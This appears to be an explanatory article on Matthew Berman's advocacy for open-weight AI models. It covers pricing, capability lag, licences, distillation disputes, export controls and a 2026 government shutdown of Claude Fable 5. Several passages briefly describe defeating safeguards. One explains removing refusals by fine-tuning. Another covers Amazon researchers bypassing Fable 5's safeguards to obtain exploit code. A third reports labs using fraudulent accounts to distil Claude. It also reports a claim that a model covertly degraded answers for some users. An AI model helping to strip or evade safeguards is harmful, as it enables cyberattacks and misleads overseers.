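# Matthew Berman on open-source AI models and open weights

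## Who Matthew Berman is and what open weights are

Matthew Berman is a US-based YouTuber and newsletter publisher who tests new AI models and reports on the companies that build them. He has long favoured models that anyone can download and run, and in 2026 he opposed efforts to restrict them. A finished large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its developer can either publish that file or keep it on its own servers and sell access. Berman wants more developers to publish their weights. In *Open vs. Closed Source AI*, Martin summarised one of Berman's videos for members of a woodworking forum, saying that Berman sees open-source AI as a public good that spreads power and lets more people innovate.

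### The channel and the company

Berman worked in software before moving into AI. According to PrometheusRoot's unsigned profile, *Matthew Berman*, he founded Sonar Technologies, grew it to 25 people, sold it in 2019 and started making AI videos in early 2023.

The channel's audience has grown by about a third since the spring of 2025. It had 466,000 subscribers on 12 May 2025, according to vidIQ's *Matthew Berman YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). In August 2026 his company reported more than 623,000 subscribers and an average of over 90,000 views per video, according to AI Engineer's *State of the Union* (2026), a page about a conference panel he joined. An outside tracker, CreatorDB's *Matthew_Berman* (2026), put the number of subscribers at 630,000 on 25 August. Video Highlight's undated *Matthew Berman* lists 685 videos. That figure is best read as a minimum, because vidIQ counted 619 in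 May 2025, when he was uploading about three a week, and at that pace he would have passed 685 by October 2025.

Most of Berman's videos react to that week's releases. In April 2025 he published *LLaMA 4 is HERE! Meta Just COOKED* and, a day later, *Major Llama DRAMA*. When he tests a model himself, he gives it a small set of puzzles, coding tasks and trick questions and reads the answers aloud on camera. PrometheusRoot describes this as a way to get a quick feel for a model, not an academic evaluation. That seems right, because a few questions, asked once each, cannot rank two strong models. When Berman claims that an open model has caught up with a closed one, the evidence is therefore mostly published benchmark scores, often the developer's own.

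He also interviews executives on his podcast, including some from companies that keep their best models closed. Guests have included Greg Brockman and Mark Chen of OpenAI and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business.

Berman founded Forward Future, the company behind all this, with Nick Wentz. It publishes a daily newsletter called *The Future Today* and runs a live show on Fridays with, by its own count, more than 25,000 viewers a week. Forward Future's *About* claims more than 800,000 daily readers for the newsletter, but its page for advertisers, *Where professionals learn about AI*, lists more than 75,000 subscribers. The lower number is safer, since the company repeated it in its August 2026 media kit and a daily email is unlikely to have ten times as many readers as subscribers.

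### What a user can do with the weights

A language model produces text by putting the user's words through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets them. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the working model.

People who use a closed model don't get its weights. They type into the owner's app, or their software sends requests to the owner's servers through a paid interface. The owner sees each request, sets the price, decides which version of the model replies and can close the account. A guest on a Lawfare podcast told Kevin Frazier that developers can download an open-weight model's weights, build the model into another system, modify it and inspect it.

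The model can therefore run offline, so nothing the user types leaves the machine. How practical this is depends on the model's size. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 21 billion weights and runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to an unsigned summary of Berman's video about it, headed *Matthew Berman*. It fits because each weight can be compressed to about half a byte, which makes a file of between 10 and 11 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, has 1.66 trillion weights, according to Summyt's *My Honest Thoughts about Deepseek*, a summary of another of his videos. At the same compression it would need about 830 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has.

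In practice, open weights for models of that size let customers choose who hosts the model. Any company with enough chips can load the weights and rent out access, and customers who dislike one host's price, location or privacy terms can switch to another and keep the same model. A closed model is available only from its owner and partners the owner approves.

Users can also keep a version for good, because a file on their own disk keeps working even if the owner retires that version or a government intervenes. Owners of closed models retire old versions, and Fortune (2026) reported that the US government effectively banned Anthropic's most powerful Claude models for several weeks over security concerns.

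Modifying a model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is training the finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training because it only makes small changes to weights that already work. For instance, a law firm could fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing requests.

That second use affects safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are outside the model. Filters on the owner's servers check requests and answers, and staff look into suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can try to remove those by fine-tuning. Anthropic bases much of its case against open weights on this point, according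 to Martin, and names cyberattacks and biological weapons as the risks.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, records its answers and trains a second, usually smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student gains much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into six small students and published them with R1 in January 2025. OpenAI treats distillation of its models by outsiders as grounds for closing an account. Downing (2026) reported in *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* that the YouTuber PewDiePie says OpenAI banned him twice for distillation while he was building Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers.

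### What a developer gives up

OpenAI could shut PewDiePie out because he was working through its servers. A developer that has published its weights cannot cut off users this way. If it takes down the download page, people who already have the file can still copy and share it, and if it releases a corrected version, nobody has to install it. It also cannot see what people ask the model on their own machines, so it will not notice a user who is planning a crime. Publication is in practice permanent, while a decision to keep weights closed can be reversed at any time, which is a reason for caution even among people who think most releases do more good than harm.

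Some control remains. The licence still legally binds users, though that may mean little against someone who hides. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so most of their users depend on commercial hosts, which can drop a model or be pressured to do so. The loss of control is therefore greatest for small models, which are also less capable.

### Open weights and open source

Berman usually says "open source" where others say "open weight". Video Highlight lists his video on OpenAI's August 2025 release as *OpenAI Dropped a FRONTIER Open-Source Model*. In a video on DeepSeek R1, he used both terms: "Open-source, open weights, I cannot stress that enough."

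The older term, "open source", has a stricter meaning. It grew out of the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders believed people should be free to run, study and change a program, and to share both the original and their changed versions. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces this history and explains why the term fits AI poorly. For ordinary software, the source code is enough because a programmer can read it and see what the program does, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Weights resemble a compiled program, which a user can run and even patch without learning how its makers built it.

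Many developers therefore hold that an open-source model has to come with its training data as well. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition, asks for slightly less in its 2024 definition for AI: the weights, the code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss all fall short of that. They are open-weight models, and their licences differ:

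- The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for both R1 and V4, lets anyone use, change, share and sell the model as long as the copyright and licence notice stays with it.
- Apache 2.0, OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss, gives much the same freedom, adds an explicit grant of the developer's relevant patents and requires people who pass on altered files to mark the changes.
- Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and everyone else has to respect a list of prohibited uses.

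Young cites the Open Source Initiative's complaint that Llama's terms forbid commercial reuse. That was true of the first LLaMA, which Meta released for research in February 2023. Since Llama 2, released later that year, the Initiative has objected to the remaining limits on who may use the model and for what.

A lab that releases one model under a permissive licence is not bound to do the same with its next. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, against a recent trend among Chinese labs away from open source, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*.

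The guest on Lawfare's podcast thought that, for governments, public weights matter more than the quarrel over definitions. Berman's loose usage seems not to matter for most of his case either, because competition between hosts, lower prices and protection against losing access all follow from the weights alone. It does matter for transparency. One argument in his video on the dispute is that openness puts more "eyeballs" on the code, so that outsiders find and fix security flaws. That works for software. Outsiders can probe an open-weight model's behaviour and study its internals more than they could with a closed model, but they cannot check what it learned from, so a flaw that came from the training data may stay hidden.

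### Sponsors

Forward Future earns at least part of its income from advertising. Its page for advertisers lists a 60-second segment in one of Berman's videos at $24,250 and a whole video about a product at $90,000. Another Forward Future page, *We're building the go-to, trusted brand for everything AI*, lists the 60-second segment at $34,800. These are asking prices, and what sponsors pay is not public.

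Some of the sponsors have a stake in open models. Together AI, which rents out computing power and sells access to open models, sponsored the gpt-oss video, and viewers could try the new models on its platform. Such a company gains when good open models appear and people hear about them. The twenty past partners that Forward Future names include Meta, the maker of Llama; Groq and Cerebras, two chip companies that also host open models; and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry and has argued publicly for open models. In his video on the dispute, Berman told viewers that Nvidia could profit from cheaper AI, because people may use so much more of it that demand for chips rises. In August 2026, CreatorDB listed his recent sponsors as Hostinger, Zapier, DigitalOcean, Higgsfield and Recall, which mostly sell web hosting and software tools and have less of a stake in open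 models.

There is no evidence that any of these companies shaped Berman's views on open weights. His partners also have interests on both sides of the dispute, since Amazon's cloud business, another past partner, sells access to Anthropic's closed Claude models.

### The record of what he has said

Berman makes his case mostly in videos, which averaged 19 minutes in 2025. Little of it is in writing, apart from his posts on X and the notes to podcasts on which he has appeared. Forward Future, the company he runs, publishes essays on the subject, but they are mainly by other people, whose arguments are not necessarily his. It credits Kim Isenberg with an April 2025 *Original* on open versus closed source. Its 2026 listing of *Originals* includes Ahmad Osman's case for running models at home and David Shapiro's *Anthropic Is Not on Your Side*. The same listing has one article on an open model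 under Berman's own name, about DeepSeek V4, dated 28 April 2026.

For many of the videos, the closest thing to a text is a summary, often written by a machine. These summaries are decent evidence of which topics Berman covered but much weaker evidence of how firmly he held a view. For example, Summyt's summary of the DeepSeek V4 video describes Chinese distillation of American models as theft and a serious threat, then soon afterwards describes Berman as doubting that what DeepSeek did was theft at all. Most likely, he first reported the US government's position and then gave his own, and the software confused the two.

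The January 2025 video on DeepSeek R1 is better documented, because GoTranscript's *DeepSeek R1* (2025) transcribes it in full. The transcript garbles some names ("Quen" for Qwen, "Lama" for Llama) and identifies the presenter only as "Speaker 1". The attribution to Berman is based on a blog post from the same week, also titled *DeepSeek R1* (2025), which names him. The video it describes has the same two tests, one about the letters in "strawberry" and one about a marble in a glass, and the same prediction that many similar open models would soon follow.

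## Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1: the argument from price and competition

Berman's early case for open models was mainly about money. In June 2024 he discussed whether the future belonged to open or closed models on The Next Wave, Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands's podcast. According to the show notes, the conversation covered a love of open models as diverse, specific and cost-effective, and the option of swapping one for another. It also covered doubts about OpenAI's long-term future as models became commodities, meaning products that buyers treat as interchangeable and choose by price.

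The combined argument is that if several models do a job about equally well, a company can send its requests to the cheapest, so every seller has to keep its price near the lowest. Open weights add models to choose from and let many hosts sell the same one. But the argument depends on open models being about as good as closed ones.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was the first open-weight model to make that plausible at the frontier, and Berman made a video about it. It scored 128.1 on a capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, against 128.4 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts its lag at 71 days. But it was a poor example of a cheap model, because it uses all 405 billion of its weights to generate each token, which is a word or part of a word. Berman had a much better example in DeepSeek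 R1.

### The R1 video

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced such models with o1-preview in September 2024 and released the full o1 that December.

In the video transcribed in *DeepSeek R1*, Berman reads out a chart comparing R1 with o1 on six benchmarks. R1 was ahead on two sets of competition mathematics problems and, barely, on a set of bugs from real software projects. It was slightly behind on programming contests, general knowledge and graduate-level science questions. Berman calls R1 "on par" with o1, which is a fair summary, though the figures were DeepSeek's own.

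His informal tests add little to this. He typed three prompts into DeepSeek's website:

- Asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", R1 wrongly doubted that the word has only ten letters, found three Rs, wondered whether the correct spelling had two, and settled on three.
- In the marble question, someone puts a marble in a glass, turns the glass upside down on a table and then moves the glass to a microwave. R1 worked out that the marble stays on the table.
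- Asked for ten sentences ending in "apple", it got all ten right. Berman said most models still struggled with this, including o1.

These were quick checks. Berman told viewers he had not run his full set of tests in a while and offered to run them on R1 if they asked.

Berman was more excited about the terms of release. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, of which he said, "Do anything you want with it". It also let people train other models on R1's outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing models. DeepSeek had used this method, called distillation, to train smaller models of its own. The one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70 on the AIME mathematics test, against 9.3 for GPT-4o. Berman did not discuss misuse in the video.

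Berman compared R1's release to Roger Bannister's first sub-four-minute mile in 1954, which other runners soon matched. Other labs had now seen that an open reasoning model was possible, and DeepSeek had also "published the roadmap". The roadmap seems more important, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were possible but had not said how it trained them, while DeepSeek's paper described a method that others could copy.

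The method has the model write a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. Earlier methods usually trained a second model, the critic, to predict the scores. Leaving out the critic saves memory and computing power, so a lab with fewer chips can run the training.

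### Where the price gap came from

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A company generating 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $219 instead of $6,000. "This is what open source does", Berman said. "It drives down the price and increases competition."

The mechanism Berman had in mind, price competition between hosts of the same model, is real. Suppose a host rents a machine for $20 an hour, and the machine produces 3,000 tokens a second across all its customers. That is 10.8 million tokens an hour, or about $1.85 per million. If the host charges $10 per million, a rival with the same weights and a similar machine can profitably charge $5, and a third can charge $3. The price therefore falls towards the cost of computing. The owner of a closed model has no such rivals, so it can charge far more than its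 computing costs until someone else builds an equally good model.

Competition between hosts cannot explain the prices in the video, because the $2.19 was DeepSeek's own launch price, set before any other host had time to compete. The gap between DeepSeek's price and OpenAI's that day came from how little it cost DeepSeek to run the model, how little profit it wanted, and the size of OpenAI's markup.

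By Epoch AI's figures, V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took about an eleventh of the training computation of Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher. R1 is also cheap to run because it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Outsiders can't work out how much of the 27-fold price gap with o1 this efficiency explains, because OpenAI has not published o1's size or running costs.

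On 31 January, eleven days after R1, OpenAI removed most of the price gap by releasing o3-mini, a closed model, at $4.40 per million output tokens, twice DeepSeek's price. o3-mini scores about a point below o1's 142.7 in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 did not prompt the model, although it may have influenced the price. DeepSeek would still have put pressure on OpenAI if it had kept R1 closed and sold it at $2.19. Openness also limited what DeepSeek or anyone else could charge for R1 later, and gave customers who did not want to send their data to China a choice of hosts. Berman's claim is right about where prices go over time, but his example mostly shows the effect of a cheap new competitor.

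By 2026 companies that host open models were competing on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March.

The savings remain large, but their size depends on what one compares. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, covers the autumn report of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open weights. It gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, about 11 times as much. On a set of software engineering tasks, however, Fable 5 cost only 3.4 times as much as the newer GLM-5.3 ($13.41 per task against $3.99), with nearly equal success rates of 70% and 69%. Customers pay for every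 token a model writes while it works, so a model with cheap tokens can lose much of its price advantage by using more of them. This was also true of R1, whose long reasoning Berman showed on screen. The discount is smaller still for the most capable open model, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) priced in September at 60% of the leading closed model.

Low prices also leave open who pays for training, because hosts that compete on computing costs have nothing left over for the developer. Mozilla found that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Some developers can accept this because they make money elsewhere. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert said Nvidia and Amazon are interested in open models because cheap models help them sell chips and cloud services. Others are changing their terms. Amazon released its Ergo model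 in December 2026 under a revenue-sharing licence, a type that Lambert's co-host Florian Brand called increasingly common. If hosts have to share revenue, they will pass that cost on to customers, and prices will stay above the cost of computing.

The doubts raised about OpenAI in the 2024 podcast have not come true so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, much of it from coding and other agent work, and described commoditisation as a fear about the future. Customers have kept paying a high premium for the best model, even when it leads by only a few months.

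### How far behind open models are

The size of that lead matters for the price argument because a cheap model puts pressure on an expensive one only if it can do the same work. In the R1 video, Berman said he had "been saying for a while" that open models were three to six months behind, and that R1 had come about three months after o1. The interval was actually 130 days if he meant o1-preview, or about six weeks if he meant the full version. Raschka's measurement of 130 days is within Berman's three-to-six-month range.

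Most estimates of the lag take an open-weight model's score and find the date when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI and Raschka use indexes that combine many benchmarks, and Mozilla uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Estimates for hacking and other cyber skills come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported.

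| What is measured | When | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General capability | November 2026 | 2 to 5 months | 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) at release | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
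| Amazon Ergo (US) at release | December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Cyber skills | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The figures for single models measure the lag on release day, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. All the estimates leave out the closed labs' unreleased models.

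Berman's rule has held up well on general benchmarks for almost two years, and there is little sign that the lag will shrink to zero. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December. He doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was still three months behind on that date.

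The rule holds less well on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a reason in his review *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*. He thinks GLM-5.2 was very likely distilled from Claude, and that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones. Open models are particularly weak at science. 凤凰网 reports that on one benchmark of scientific computing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models tested scored under 10%.

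Open models have also taken longer to catch up in practical work than on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, capable of much of the coding and agent work behind Anthropic's commercial success. Anthropic's breakthrough in that work was Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* reported in May 2026 that there was still no open equivalent. Kimi K3 came out in July, which makes the lag for this kind of work about eight months. Three to six months is therefore a good estimate of the lag on benchmarks, but somewhat optimistic for demanding work.

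### Berman's other predictions

Berman applied his rule to o3, the successor to o1, and expected an open model to match it within three months, by about 20 April 2025. He was wrong. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April, and no open model matched it that week. The closest early challenger was Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, released on 25 July, which scores 145.8 in Epoch AI's index against o3's 147.3. The margins of error overlap so much that this could count as a match, 100 days after o3's release. The first open model to score higher than o3 appears to be Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a year after the prediction. It scores 148.2, a lead that is also within the margins of error. Berman's mistake was partly to count from the announcement, when outsiders could not yet use o3 or learn from its outputs.

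He was right that a "flood" of open reasoning models would follow R1. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, followed by the French company Mistral with Magistral Small in June, OpenAI with gpt-oss in August and Moonshot with Kimi K2 Thinking in November. In its spring 2026 report, as summarised in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, Hugging Face credits R1 with setting off releases by Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and others. R1 probably sped this up more than it started it, since Alibaba had already published a preview of an open reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024.

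In a June 2026 reply, Berman made a bolder prediction that a local model close to Claude Opus 4.8 was six months away. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reported that Claude Fable 5 overtook it on a leading ranking within about a week. By early December, on Raschka's figures, the open-weight model Amazon Ergo had caught up with Fable 5, and another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Fable 5.1. Open-weight models of roughly the quality Berman had in mind were therefore available within his six months.

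Neither model is local in the usual sense of running on a person's own computer. Ergo has about a trillion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is much bigger, according to Lambert. Even at half a byte per weight, Ergo needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, so a company could run it on its own servers, but hardly anyone could at home. When Berman made the prediction, the models that fit on a good home computer were far weaker. Willison (2026) quotes Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and who used the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 almost daily. Gerganov called it very capable, but used it for "small mundane tasks".

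## DeepSeek V4 and the Fable 5 shutdown: who controls access to models

Two events in 2026 gave Berman reasons besides price to care about open weights. In April, DeepSeek released V4, and he worried that its low price would tempt American companies to build on Chinese technology. In June, Anthropic switched off its newest models for every customer after an order from the US government. Berman then told people to run a model on their own hardware.

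### Close to the frontier and much cheaper

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and Berman published *My Honest Thoughts about Deepseek* a day later. According to Summyt, he thought V4 was slightly behind the best closed models, but good enough for most companies and far cheaper.

He was right about the price. Willison lists Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and Flash at $0.28, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

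His claim about quality needs more qualification. DeepSeek's own benchmark table showed Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each already one version old. But the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some with secret questions. Pro came fairly close to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs in well-known software projects (74% against 81%), but did much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 78%). These results make "good enough" plausible for routine work but doubtful for unusual work.

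The discount also shrinks against American models of similar quality. The closest match CAISI found was GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model. Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. A company that needed only V4's level of performance could get it from OpenAI at a similar price, though it could not download the model.

### The risks of building on Chinese models

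Berman saw security risks for American companies that adopted V4, and economic and cultural risks for the country. He worried that investors might not earn back the huge sums they had put into American AI, and that Chinese developers would gain influence over what people read. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were making the shift he feared, from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones.

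A company can limit the security risk by running V4 itself or renting it from an American host, so that its data does not go to DeepSeek. Any flaw or political slant that DeepSeek trained into the weights would remain.

Some evidence for the cultural risk comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted them as training data, to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A user could try to remove this behavior by fine-tuning, but would first have to notice it.

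Berman's economic worry is hard to reconcile with his praise of R1 for driving down prices, because the same low prices that save customers money threaten the return on American investment. He proposed that American labs release more open models and make their models cheaper. That would reduce dependence on China, but a cheap open model from an American lab would hurt the closed labs' revenue as much as a Chinese one would.

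American labs moved faster on price than on openness. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its closed GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which Luna scored 51 points at about 5 cents per task. An updated DeepSeek V4 Flash, released a day after the price cut, scored 50 at about 3 cents. Among open-weight models, China's Kimi K3 led with 57, while Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 40. Amazon's stronger Ergo came only in December.

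### Whether export controls work

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In the video, Berman said these controls were only partly working. China had less computing power, but its labs made up for some of the shortage with better algorithms.

Chinese labs do run short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after presenting the model in July because it could not meet demand. DeepSeek's models have also become much more efficient. When handling a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing that text.

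Anthropic rejects the conclusion that the Chinese labs have overcome the controls through ingenuity. It argues that their progress depends in significant part on capabilities they extracted from American models, and that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, which would make distillation a reason to keep the controls.

Anthropic's argument explains little of V4's low cost, though it better explains the quality of V4's answers. Training a model on Claude's answers can improve its own answers, but it doesn't reveal how to build a model that needs less memory. DeepSeek's savings came from V4's design, which the company has published.

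According to another summary of the video, Berman suggests that the controls may even have pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient. That may be true, but every lab saves money by using fewer chips. OpenAI, which can buy the best chips, also credited efficiency gains for its July price cuts. Some Chinese labs may also have got around the controls. SmarterX reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips.

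### The distillation dispute

On 23 April, two days before Berman's video, Kratsios issued a memo accusing groups, mainly Chinese, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. A House committee had just advanced a bill to name the groups responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Berman covered the accusation in the video. Summyt quotes a line from the video about stealing American AI, but The Next Web's report shows that the words are Kratsios's.

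Berman doubted that the charge applied to DeepSeek. He pointed out that Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, against millions for Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab. He suggested that DeepSeek might have been comparing its model with Claude on benchmarks, which can look much like distillation from the outside.

His numbers match Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek (about 1% of the total), 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

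His innocent explanation doesn't fit well with the rest of Anthropic's report. In a benchmark comparison, DeepSeek would ask Claude questions and score its answers, but Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do the scoring, using a written list of criteria. In subjects where no program can check the answer, such scores can replace the right-or-wrong checks used to train R1. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the steps of reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced them to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

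The 150,000 exchanges may not be a trivial amount either. They contain far less text than the 32 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V4, but later training uses much smaller datasets. DeepSeek trained the small models distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from a competitor that supports export controls, although Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of it. In its technical documentation for V4, DeepSeek says its own researchers produced the question-and-answer pairs used in the model's later training, and that a small portion may be based on users' input. The documentation does not mention other companies' models.

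Whether any of this was theft depends on how theft is defined. DeepSeek did not take Claude's weights. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objects that the labs used fraudulent accounts to get around its terms and its ban on access from China. According to Martin, Berman's video that summer on open and closed AI made a similar distinction between learning from a competitor and illegally extracting parts of its product. Martin says Berman wanted clear, legally sound rules instead of a blanket ban on open models. This position is stronger than his April defence of DeepSeek because it does not depend on how many exchanges there were.

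### A ban on Chinese models

The dispute intensified in July over Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had developed the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and there was talk of banning the most advanced Chinese models.

Distillation from Fable 5 probably explains only a small part of K3's quality. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says American closed models contributed, if at all, only to "a relatively small degree". Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that its score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Fable 5 had also been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot presented K3, so Moonshot had little time to use it for more than the last stages of training.

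Berman argued that a ban could backfire by isolating the United States while the rest of the world standardised on Chinese technology. This seems right for a general ban, since American companies would lose the cheap models while their competitors abroad kept them. Nearly 200 companies formed an association to lobby against a cutoff. *Open Source vs. Closed Source* (Coogan, 2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that bans or sanctions would fail anyway.

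The argument is weaker against narrower measures. Washington could, for example, keep Chinese models out of government systems without cutting off ordinary businesses. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, expected the administration to discourage companies by creating legal uncertainty, without a formal ban. That could work on large companies and commercial hosts, but it would hardly affect someone who has already downloaded the weights.

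### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

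The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic switched the models off for them too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's series of open-weight models. The order therefore blocked foreign users from Fable 5, but they could still use other models to find these vulnerabilities.

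Anthropic's own control over the model also drew criticism. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic had at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. After protests, the company made the restriction visible but kept it. Ng expected the government's order to push other countries to invest in open models, which no foreign government could switch off.

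The shutdown is good evidence that a government can cut off a closed model within hours. It is weaker evidence of how much harm that does, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. One benefit of central control is that Anthropic could apply this filter to every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

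### What a household can run

Berman reacted on 13 June, the day after the order, with a post urging people to run a model locally and "go into debt if you have to". Whether this is good advice depends first on memory, because the computer has to hold the model's weights:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers often store weights at 16 or 8 bits each, and users can round them to 4 bits to save memory, usually with a small loss of quality.

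| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | DeepSeek's file | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | – | A good laptop |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 160 GB | A very expensive home computer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 865 GB | A data-centre server |
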